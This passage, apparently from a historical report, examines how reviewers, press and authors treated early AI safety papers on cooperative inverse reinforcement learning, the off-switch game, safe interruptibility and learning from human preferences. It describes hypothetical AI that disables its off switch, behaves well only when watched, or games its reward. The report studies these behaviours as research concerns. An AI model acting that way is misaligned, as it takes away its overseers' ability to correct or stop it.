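The other disputed proof was for the theorem that an expert demonstration is not always the human's best choice. Reviewer 4 wrote that the proof was not mathematically sound but did not say why. A single game in which another choice is better is enough to prove the theorem, and anyone can check the office-supply game with simple arithmetic.

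Reviewer 2 also found it strange that both players know the probabilities of the different values of θ, and suggested treating these probabilities as the robot's own prior belief. This would be more natural, but a human who did not know the robot's prior could not work out how to teach it, because the best lesson depends on what the robot already believes.

### The objection to "Nash equilibrium"

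The submission used the term "Nash equilibrium" for the solution of a CIRL game. Reviewer 2 thought the term was a poor choice because it comes from the study of non-cooperative games. Reviewer 3 pointed out that a game can have several Nash equilibria with different values, and wanted a reason for using the concept here.

Suppose a manager and a robot each choose one of two loading bays without consulting each other. Each earns 10 if they meet at the large bay, 1 if they meet at the small bay, and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at the small bay is a Nash equilibrium, because if either switched alone, both payoffs would fall from 1 to 0. But it is a bad solution for two players who want the same thing. The pair of policies with the highest total reward is a better target, and it sends both players to the large bay.

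This target leaves part of Reviewer 3's problem unsolved. If the reward were 10 at both bays, two pairs of policies would tie for best, and the players could still fail to coordinate if each followed a different pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this difficulty in a footnote and left it for future work. Reviewer 3 asked them to discuss it more.

### A request for more motivation

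Reviewer 3's other comments bear most directly on how the paper presented its purpose. The reviewer did not think the theoretical results were deep, and thought the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was. They wanted a motivating example "much earlier" (the first one in the version they read was on page 6), more intuition for why the problem matters, and a description of important real situations that the model fits. They also asked for more about King Midas, since some readers might not know the story.

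The reviewer had presumably read the introduction, which quoted Wiener on machines with the wrong purpose and cited Bostrom on the future of humanity. They did not find these references sufficient reason to study the game. They asked for practical scenarios, but did not object to the long-term concern or ask for less of it. One reviewer's comment cannot show how NIPS reviewers in general would have responded, but it does not fit the idea that talk of risk was the main obstacle to the paper's acceptance.

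### The reviews of the preferences paper

The three reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' preferences paper disagreed about how much it added. Reviewer 1 recommended accepting it, citing an important problem, an interesting approach, well-conducted experiments and promising results, and expected it to get a lot of attention. Reviewer 2 called it a "trivially extension" of existing methods to much larger problems. Reviewer 3 considered it interesting, clear and technically sound but "rather incremental".

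Reviewer 3 compared it with the 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues, whose method had a similar structure. The reviewer was less enthusiastic if the main change was to use a neural network and apply the method to simulated robots and Atari games. That description of the contribution is accurate. The authors also presented it as one of scale, so the disagreement was about whether scale was enough.

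The long-term concern has some bearing on that disagreement. A reader who wants to know whether people could communicate complex goals to powerful AI systems will care a great deal whether a method works only on toy problems, while a reader who judges a paper by its new algorithms will care much less. The introduction includes the concern about communicating goals, but neither sceptical reviewer mentioned it.

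Reviewer 3 was also troubled that, on the robotics tasks, agents that learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents that saw the true reward. The reviewer argued that this should be impossible, because a program had derived the comparisons from the true reward, so they could not contain more information than that reward.

The argument is right about information but not about learning. Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and the true reward is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. Adding a small reward for each step towards the door keeps the goal the same, but a robot that learns by trial and error will find the door much sooner. A learned reward can help in the same way if it also rewards the behaviour that leads to success.

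Reviewer 1 suspected something similar, that people judge a clip by its value, meaning the future reward they expect to follow it, and not only by the reward collected in the clip. The contractors who preferred any progress towards passing a car in Enduro seem to have done this. The published paper gives much the same explanation for the surprising result, attributing it to rewarding behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Reviewer 3 described the authors' explanation as the learned reward being "smoother" and did not find it satisfying. The authors may have improved the explanation after reading the reviews, or Reviewer 3 may have paraphrased it loosely. The submitted text would show which, but it is not public.

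Reviewer 1 also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, which matters for any use of the method outside games. A good score on the hidden reward shows only that the agent behaved well in the situations it reached. The reward model could still be wrong in others, as it was for the Pong agents that played endless rallies.

### Seven reviews without a word about long-term risk

None of the seven reviews mentions long-term risk, superintelligence or the control of advanced AI. None uses the term "value alignment" either, even though the CIRL paper's abstract offers a formal definition of it. The paper's four reviewers summarized its formalism without the problem it was meant to define. Their summaries describe a model for learning from demonstrations, a framework for cooperation between a human and a robot, a game in which the human has a reason to be informative, and an inverse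 RL problem stated as a game.

The paper's layout may explain this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used "value alignment" in the abstract, introduction and discussion of related work, but not in the definition of the game, the theorems or the experiments, so a reviewer could summarise the technical content without using the term.

The reviews don't show whether the reviewers objected to the long-term concern or even noticed it. The review form covered quality, novelty, impact and clarity, all of which a reviewer can assess without giving an opinion on the future of AI. Reviewers who agreed with the introduction had no reason to comment on it, and those who thought it far-fetched could ignore two sentences and still check the theorems.

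In the survey of machine-learning authors, 30% of respondents thought that Russell's problem was unreal or unimportant. If the seven reviewers had been a random sample of such people, the chance that none of them held this view would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so at least one reviewer probably held it and did not write about it. Reviewers are not a random sample, so the exact figure means little, but it would be rash to treat their silence as agreement.

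Objections such as "the introduction is too speculative" could also have come up in private, when reviewers and area chairs discussed papers after the authors had replied.

### A paper that opened with general intelligence

El Mhamdi and colleagues were less reserved in another NIPS paper, which extended safe interruptibility to several agents. They began their introduction by linking reinforcement learning to "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They then mentioned newspaper reports about a "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. They called these reports misleading because installing a switch is easy, and the real challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it. They introduced their example of Adam's and Bob's self-driving cars only after this discussion.

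A line-numbered draft kept by the authors' university is probably close to what the reviewers read. It contains several small mistakes that one reviewer listed, including a definition with the wrong name. It already has the opening about general intelligence.

The three public reviews of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues do not mention that opening either. Two of the reviewers called the paper well motivated and praised its example about cars. Reviewer 3 wrote that the example "clearly illustrates the need for the research in this area". Reviewer 1 also liked it but wondered whether cars of different brands would share information about interruptions, as the proposed solution seems to require.

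The reviewers otherwise raised the same kinds of points as the CIRL reviewers. Reviewer 1 found a missing condition in a proof and asked how the new definition relates to Orseau and Armstrong's. Reviewer 2 considered the setting very limited. The theory covers only agents that store their estimates in a table, while most applications need neural networks, and it does not apply to on-policy methods. Reviewer 2 also wanted at least a synthetic experiment showing how much better the method could do when the agents were not interrupted in the worst possible way.

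Reviewers' silence about the far future was therefore not limited to papers that played it down. A more open introduction drew no complaint at the same conference, so the CIRL and preferences reviews are weaker evidence that careful wording protected those papers. The comparison does not show how reviewers would have treated a paper that opened with human extinction, because El Mhamdi and colleagues gave general intelligence only one sentence and did not claim that it would be dangerous.

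These reviews also contain the only public comments by reviewers on Orseau and Armstrong's idea. Reviewer 3 wrote that the original paper had "opened many avenues of research to explore" and that the extension addressed an important problem. All three reviewers used the term "safe interruptibility" freely, whereas none of the CIRL reviewers used "value alignment". The terms' different roles may explain this. The theorems are about safe interruptibility, so nobody could review the paper without mentioning it.

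### What changed in the CIRL paper

The CIRL paper exists in a version from June 2016 and one from November, after NIPS had accepted it. The June version may not be exactly what the reviewers read. NIPS stopped taking submissions at the end of May, and the preprint appeared in June, so the authors had time to make changes in between. A comparison can still show which of the reviewers' requests the final text meets:

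| Request | November 2016 version |
|---|---|
| Explain King Midas | A sentence tells how his wish led to disaster |
| Replace or justify "Nash equilibrium" | The solution is now an "optimal policy pair" |
| Discuss what happens with several best solutions | A footnote still leaves this for future work |
| Explain a symbol for the robot's belief | The result is stated in words, without the symbol |
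| Use different letters for the human and the length of the game | Both are still H |
| Treat the prior as the robot's own | Both players still know it |
| Test the model with real data | All experiments are still simulations |

The two clearest changes between June and November are the explanation of King Midas and the move from Nash equilibria to optimal policy pairs. Both match what the reviewers asked for, and both were easy to make. The second was incomplete, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still wrote of an "equilibrium" in their discussion of teaching and in the office-supply example. The final paper has no experiment with real people, which would have taken much longer.

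The November version also distinguishes more clearly between finding the best pair of policies and getting two independent players to follow it, and states more firmly that a person cannot be programmed to do so. No reviewer explicitly asked for this change in the public reviews, but it is a partial concession to those who doubted that the model would work in practice.

Both versions include the sentence about "long-term implications" for humanity, with its citation of Bostrom, and the final paper still begins and ends with Wiener. The authors therefore kept the long-term concern after reading the reviews, and none of the public reviews had asked them to remove it. The only change to that part of the introduction made it slightly longer by adding the Midas story, an example of a badly stated goal.

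This comparison cannot show whether the authors softened the paper before submitting it. If they did, the milder wording would be in the June version too, and the reviewers would have seen only that wording.

### What changed in the other papers

The off-switch paper has a version from November 2016 and one from June 2017, two months before IJCAI. In the later version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shortened the full proofs to sketches, dropped the second diagram and wrote a longer conclusion. The opening about misbehaving AI is the same in both.

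No public review explains these changes. A page limit would explain the shorter proofs but not the longer conclusion. A reviewer may have asked for more discussion of the model's limitations, or the authors may have added it on their own.

The longer conclusion does describe an important limit: the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch. Suppose the robot in the hotel example could find out whether Alice would like the hotel by reading her old travel reviews. If it disabled the switch, read the reviews and then decided for itself, the expected result would be 6, the same as asking a perfectly rational Alice. If Alice made the wrong decision 10% of the time, asking her would yield only 5, so the robot would do better to disable the switch and read the reviews. The authors could have left this limit out without weakening any theorem, so including it made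 the paper more candid about the concern it began with.

The link between reviews and revisions is easier to see for the multi-agent paper. Reviewer 1 pointed out that the paper called its central definition "safe interruptibility", a name Orseau and Armstrong had already used for theirs. In the published version, El Mhamdi and colleagues renamed it "dynamic safe interruptibility", but they did not follow the reviewer's advice to use standard notation for intervals. The sentence about artificial general intelligence is unchanged.

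The preferences paper can't be compared with its submission, because there is no public copy of the submission. None of the three reviews mentions the paragraph on CIRL, which appears only in the longer version. Lack of space is the most likely reason the printed version omits it.

### The reviews that nobody can read

All of these reviews are of papers that NIPS accepted. Reviews of rejected papers, where complaints about speculation would be most likely to appear, are not public. The missing reviews matter most for judging whether long-term concerns hurt a paper's chances.

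An invented example shows how misleading the public reviews could be. Suppose 100 papers discuss long-term risk, and reviewers complain about this in 40 of them. Suppose also that the conference accepts 25% of the papers without a complaint but only 5% of those with one. It then accepts 15 papers of the first kind and 2 of the second:

| | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint about long-term risk | 60 | 15 |
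| Complaint about long-term risk | 40 | 2 |
| Share with a complaint | 40% | 12% |

In this example, a complaint cuts a paper's chance of acceptance to a fifth, but someone who read only the public reviews would find a complaint in about one paper in eight and might conclude that reviewers rarely minded. A reader who looked at three accepted papers, as this report does, would find no complaints about 69% of the time.

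The real numbers could be quite different, and reviewers may almost never have complained. The public reviews fit both situations about equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the reviews of rejected papers that discussed long-term risk and reviews of similar papers that did not.

The same selection limits which objections are visible. Reviewers doubted CIRL's proofs, novelty and practical value, and they called the preferences paper incremental, but both papers were accepted. An objection that always led to rejection in 2016 and 2017 would not appear in any public review.

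## What the authors told other audiences

The public reviews cannot show what the authors would have written without reviewers to satisfy. Announcements, talks and interviews are better evidence, because their audiences had no say in whether a conference accepted a paper. If the authors toned down the long-term concern for reviewers, they should have stated it more strongly elsewhere. But a stronger statement elsewhere would not prove that they toned it down for reviewers, since people choose their words for every audience, including press offices and listeners of a podcast about AI risk.

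### Two announcements of the interruptibility paper

UAI had accepted Orseau and Armstrong's paper by June 2016, so publicity could no longer affect the reviews. Armstrong was a research associate at MIRI and a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, and both organisations announced the paper.

MIRI wrote for readers who already took superintelligence seriously. Its announcement linked the paper to corrigibility and to the danger that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would defend them. If people could correct such a system, they would have more room to find the right goals by trial and error. MIRI stated the long-term motive much more strongly than the paper did in its one paragraph about superintelligence. It also tied the paper to wrong goals, although Orseau and Armstrong assumed a correct reward function. MIRI was describing the research programme it thought the paper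 belonged to, and the theorems cover only a small part of that programme.

The Future of Humanity Institute wrote for a wider public and did not mention superintelligence. Its first example was a Mars rover that engineers train on Earth. When the rover goes out of bounds, they shut it down, carry it back to the start and turn it on again. Nobody will be able to do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to take these interruptions into account. The second was an automated delivery vehicle that nobody fully trusts and that should not learn to behave differently when people are watching. This second example is closer to the long-term concern, because a system that behaves well only under observation would pass every test its operators gave it.

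In the same announcement, Armstrong said that any agent tends to avoid changing its current values, just as people would not willingly adopt an alien system of values. There was also "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community", which Armstrong attributed to the newness of the field. The announcement states the long-term motive about as strongly as the paper does, leaving out superintelligence but explaining more explicitly why an agent would resist correction. Armstrong's comment shows that one author saw the paper's likely readers as people who hadn't heard of the problem, but it doesn't mention any need to win them over with careful wording. A version of the announcement, the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), appeared on 8 June.

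Armstrong also posted the text on an online forum whose members were used to discussing such risks, and they asked about its weak points. One reader doubted that anyone could rely on the button in an emergency if the agent has to ignore some presses to learn. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone replying on the authors' behalf said they were still working on this problem.

Another reader imagined an AI that escapes, finds the paper on the internet and kills everyone in case someone has installed an off switch it doesn't know about. One respondent accepted that the approach assumes the AI knows everything about its off switch, and added that an AI willing to kill for this reason would badly need an off switch. The discussion was far blunter about catastrophe than the paper, but it was readers who raised the subject.

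### The "big red button" in the newspapers

Orseau and Armstrong used the phrase "big red button" in their abstract, and within days it was in headlines. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* quoted the abstract at length and correctly reported that Q-learning is already safely interruptible while Sarsa needs a change. But Orseau and Armstrong were not immediately available for interview, and the article instead included remarks from Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute, on how powerful superintelligent machines might be.

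Newsweek began with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a tweet by Elon Musk comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and concluded that the paper's methods "could one day save the world, or at least humanity". Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* called the institute the research institution of "A.I. doomsayer Nick Bostrom". Both articles presented superintelligence as the reason for the paper, although Orseau and Armstrong had given it one paragraph.

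Some coverage also got the result backwards. ZME Science reported that the framework would make it impossible for machines to ignore commands to turn off, but the agents in the paper ignore some button presses by design. The theorems are about what an agent learns from interruptions, and they assume that the button works. Motherboard's *Google Researchers Have Come Up With an AI Kill Switch* had an equally dramatic headline but described the result better, as a guarantee that a machine will not learn to resist people who intervene. It left out that the guarantee holds only in the limit.

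Orseau's remarks to the press were modest. ZME Science quoted Orseau as saying that "no system is ever going to be foolproof" and that the paper was one of the first steps. O'Flinn (2016), in *Google and Oxford University Are Developing a "Kill-Switch" for Unruly AI*, reported that Orseau defined AI safety as making sure that learning algorithms "work the way we want them to work", and illustrated this with the robot that has to come in from the rain. O'Flinn did not say where the quotations came from, so they are second-hand. If they are accurate, Orseau put the long-term motive less strongly to the public than in the paper, even though reporters would have welcomed something more alarming. That does not fit well with the idea that only reviewers were holding the authors back.

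El Mhamdi and colleagues' 2017 paper called the "big red button" reports misleading and cited three of them. They were right that the mathematics is about learning, not installing a switch, but they did not mention that the button was in Orseau and Armstrong's abstract. Their university, EPFL, then publicised their work in much the same style. Its announcement, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, warned that engineers must stop machines from learning to circumvent human commands, and presented the result as a way to keep control of a group of robots. A press office can express more worry about the future than a paper's authors do, so an institution's announcement is poor evidence of what the authors had in mind.

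### A fictional sceptic

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell gave a workshop talk, *The Off Switch*, on joint work with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. His slides introduced a fictional AI researcher called Sarah, who sees no need to worry about existential risk from advanced AI because people can just turn off any system that becomes a problem.

Hadfield-Menell replied by separating two kinds of difficulty. Shutting a machine down can be expensive, and it can be hard to tell when shutdown is necessary, but engineers deal with such problems all the time. A machine that acts to prevent its own shutdown is a different matter, and a short calculation shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose a designer fixes two rewards in advance, A for carrying out an action and S for being switched off. If the human presses the switch with probability p, a robot that leaves the decision to the human expects

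p × S + (1 − p) × A

Leaving the decision to the human is worth a weighted average of the two rewards, so it can never be worth more than the larger one. With A = 10, S = 0 and p = 0.3, it is worth 7, so the robot does better to disable the switch and get 10. If the designer raises S to 12, it is worth 10.6, so the robot does better to switch itself off at once for 12. According to the slides, the agent will be "either useless or dangerous" for almost any choice of rewards.

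The slides then reject three repairs:

- The designer could penalise the robot for switching itself off, but would then have to list every other bad action as well.
- The designer could make the robot believe that shutdown always happens at the right time. If that were true, nobody would need the switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong picture of the world.
- The designer could set A equal to S, which is the indifference approach of Soares and colleagues, but the robot would then have no reason to keep the switch working.

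The remaining option is the off-switch game, in which the robot is unsure of the rewards, and the slides already contain its main theorems.

The talk states the long-term motive slightly more strongly than the published paper. The slides use the phrase "existential risk", while the paper's abstract refers to "potential risk from a misbehaving AI system". Instead of Sarah, the paper cites a real expert who doubted that machines would resist being switched off. The argument is the same in both, which suggests that the authors did not have to disguise it to get the paper into IJCAI.

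The contrast is greater for the CIRL paper, whose first version came out in June 2016. That same month, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell asked readers to imagine that gorillas had accidentally created humans. The gorillas, now endangered, would probably regret it. Russell dismissed Hollywood's evil machine consciousness as silly and described the real problem as AI that becomes extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. The CIRL paper is about the same problem but explains it with Wiener and a vacuum cleaner. Russell was plainly choosing examples to suit the audience, as in the earlier essays for Edge. The choice of a vacuum cleaner doesn't show whether the intended audience was the reviewers or simply other researchers.

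Russell had some reason for caution in either case. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, described watching all four White House symposia on AI that summer and reported that speakers often stood up to insist that talks should cover only short-term issues. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted long-term issues discussed, and may have been quick to notice such remarks, but Conn wrote the account at the time.

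People who shared the concern easily recognized it in the papers. That December, Krakovna put CIRL first in a list of NIPS papers relevant to long-term AI safety, and also mentioned the interruptibility paper, from earlier in the year.

### What OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017

DeepMind and OpenAI each published a post about the preferences paper, one day apart. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues began with the hope that AI will help with problems such as climate change, then turned to the need to consider all its potential risks. They named the company's technical safety team before they described the method. OpenAI presented the work in its first sentence as a step towards building safe AI systems. Both posts contain almost the same warning, that getting a goal even slightly wrong can lead to undesirable or "even dangerous" behaviour.

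Safety is much more prominent in the posts than in the paper, whose abstract doesn't mention it, but the posts are less specific about the distant future. Neither post mentions superintelligence or human-level AI, while the paper cites Bostrom's book. OpenAI comes closest in its closing paragraph, where it says that the two companies will keep working together on topics that "touch on long-term AI safety". *Wired* added the idea of a "robot apocalypse" when it covered the collaboration, under a headline about heading one off.

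In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues also used a blunter term, "reward hacking", for the endless rallies the Pong agent settled into when feedback stopped early. They meant that the agent had gamed its reward function. They wrote that understanding such flaws is crucial to building systems that behave as intended, and that letting a person spot and correct bad behaviour is a crucial part of any safety system.

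Two of the paper's authors went further in interviews. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could in principle destroy humanity if it was powerful enough and people had handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with those at MIRI who thought this was the likely or default outcome, and put the chance of safety being manageable at perhaps more than 50%. He saw the work as a precaution, like installing a fire alarm, which makes sense even if most of the smoke comes from barbecues.

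In the interview, published in July 2017, months before NIPS met, Amodei gave a reason for the paper's style that was unrelated to reviewers. He said that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with Christiano and others in 2016, deliberately focuses on what can go wrong with a system rather than how powerful it is. A video game agent, a cleaning robot and an AGI can all do something dangerous if their objective is wrong. On this view, Atari experiments are the natural way to study the long-term problem, because researchers can get results now and extend them as systems improve. An author who believed this would have written much the same paper for any audience. The explanation is convenient, since it makes the cautious choice the scientifically correct one, but Amodei gave it when the work was new, so he had no past decision to defend.

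Leike gave the most direct account of the paper's purpose in a podcast interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said the method would help in the short term with tasks that were hard to specify. In the longer term, he and his coauthors were thinking about what the objective function should be "when we actually do build AGI", and he described the paper as a small step towards machines that learn what people value. This states the long-term concern much more strongly than the paper's two sentences on misalignment. The podcast appeared in March 2018, but Leike spoke of the paper as just released, so the interview was probably recorded months earlier, close to the paper's release.

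Leike also found it unhelpful that some people insisted on near-term issues such as self-driving cars and unemployment, while those who cared about the far future tended to be "very alarmist". Even the term "AI safety" seemed unfortunate to Leike, because it implied that other AI research was unsafe. Someone with these views might well write a restrained introduction out of conviction.

### What the authors recalled later

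Recollections are weaker evidence of intent than anything said in 2016 or 2017, because people tend to remember their reasons in light of what happened later. Since then, worry about advanced AI has become much more respectable among researchers, and the method in the preferences paper has become a standard way to train language models. Authors looking back may also want their old work to seem far-sighted, or want to answer critics. Their recollections are most useful when evidence from the time supports them.

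Hadfield-Menell came closest to saying that reviewers had influenced a paper's contents. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Filan asked about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine, a topic he had not found in the CIRL paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that it was probably part of the paper's motivation, but "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

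The remark was about the idea that people can pass on only a limited amount of information about what they want. Specifying a system fully would mean deciding what it should do in every situation it might meet, and people cannot imagine most of those situations. Later in the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that a "gut feeling" about such limits drives much of the concern about existential risk. So the paper left out one of the reasons behind the long-term concern but kept the concern itself in the introduction, with a citation of Bostrom. Reviewers in any field might object to a gut feeling that nobody has formalised, whatever they think of superintelligence.

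The date is also slightly wrong, since the authors submitted the paper to NIPS in 2016. Hadfield-Menell may have been describing the general climate rather than a decision about this paper, and he did not say that the authors had cut anything from a draft. No document from 2016 confirms the remark, and he made it as a guest on a podcast about existential risk, where regret about earlier caution would be welcome. Still, an author said directly that some of the motivation would not have passed review, and his statement deserves more weight than any inference from the paper's wording.

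Hadfield-Menell remembered the off-switch paper differently. One inspiration was *Corrigibility*. The other was that Russell, when he talked to AI researchers about existential risk, kept hearing that people could simply turn a dangerous system off. The group thought this answer was obviously flawed and wanted to explain the flaw so clearly that nobody could miss it. Here the formalism was a way to argue with sceptics about the long-term concern, not to hide it from them. In the slides from 2016, Sarah makes the same objection that Russell kept hearing, which supports this memory. Hadfield-Menell mentions existential risk more openly in the interview than the paper does, but any reader of the paper's introduction could have guessed the purpose he describes.

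Hadfield-Menell said "not really" when asked whether the paper had convinced anyone. By Hadfield-Menell's account, many of the sceptics had worried about research funding and a repeat of the cuts that followed the hype of the 1980s, and had since moved on to other arguments. Hadfield-Menell also recalled that existential risk had been more of a "taboo subject" in 2015, which fits what Conn saw at the White House symposia. The group still submitted a paper that opened with existential risk, and IJCAI published it.

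Russell's later statements are the strongest. *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book for general readers, is mainly about controlling superintelligent machines, and it presents the ideas behind CIRL and the off-switch game as the basis of a solution. Its first principle is that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human preferences. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell compared this principle with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Russell considers Asimov's third law, which tells a robot to protect its own existence, unnecessary because the principle already gives a machine a reason to protect itself, which disappears if people want it off. The book shows how much Russell thought was at stake by 2019, but the essays of 2014 to 2016 already express the same worry and are better evidence for the period of the papers.

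Christiano has said that the preferences paper was meant to remove a practical objection to training AI on people's evaluations of its actions, so that researchers would work on the method's deeper problems. Christiano had believed since 2015 that this method was the simplest plausible way to align AI, but expected serious problems with it, because people may be unable to judge the consequences of an action or may notice a dangerous system too late. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to took no interest in these problems because they thought the method would be too expensive to work at all.

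This account makes the long-term motive far more central than the paper does. It also shows the authors thinking about how to persuade other researchers through their choice of experiment, rather than their wording. Christiano considered using only comparisons generated by a program, until Amodei, then his manager, argued that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano was writing after the release of ChatGPT, in reply to critics who thought the method had mainly helped companies build more capable AI sooner, so he had a reason to stress its original purpose. The interviews with Amodei and Leike make the general motive credible, because both described it before the method needed defending. The details about what other researchers believed and what Amodei advised depend on Christiano's memory.

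In a later interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei briefly described the preferences paper as one of several projects by a group of colleagues who had long known the arguments about AI safety and had always worked on them "with an empirical bent". This matches what Amodei told Wiblin in 2017, before the paper appeared at NIPS.
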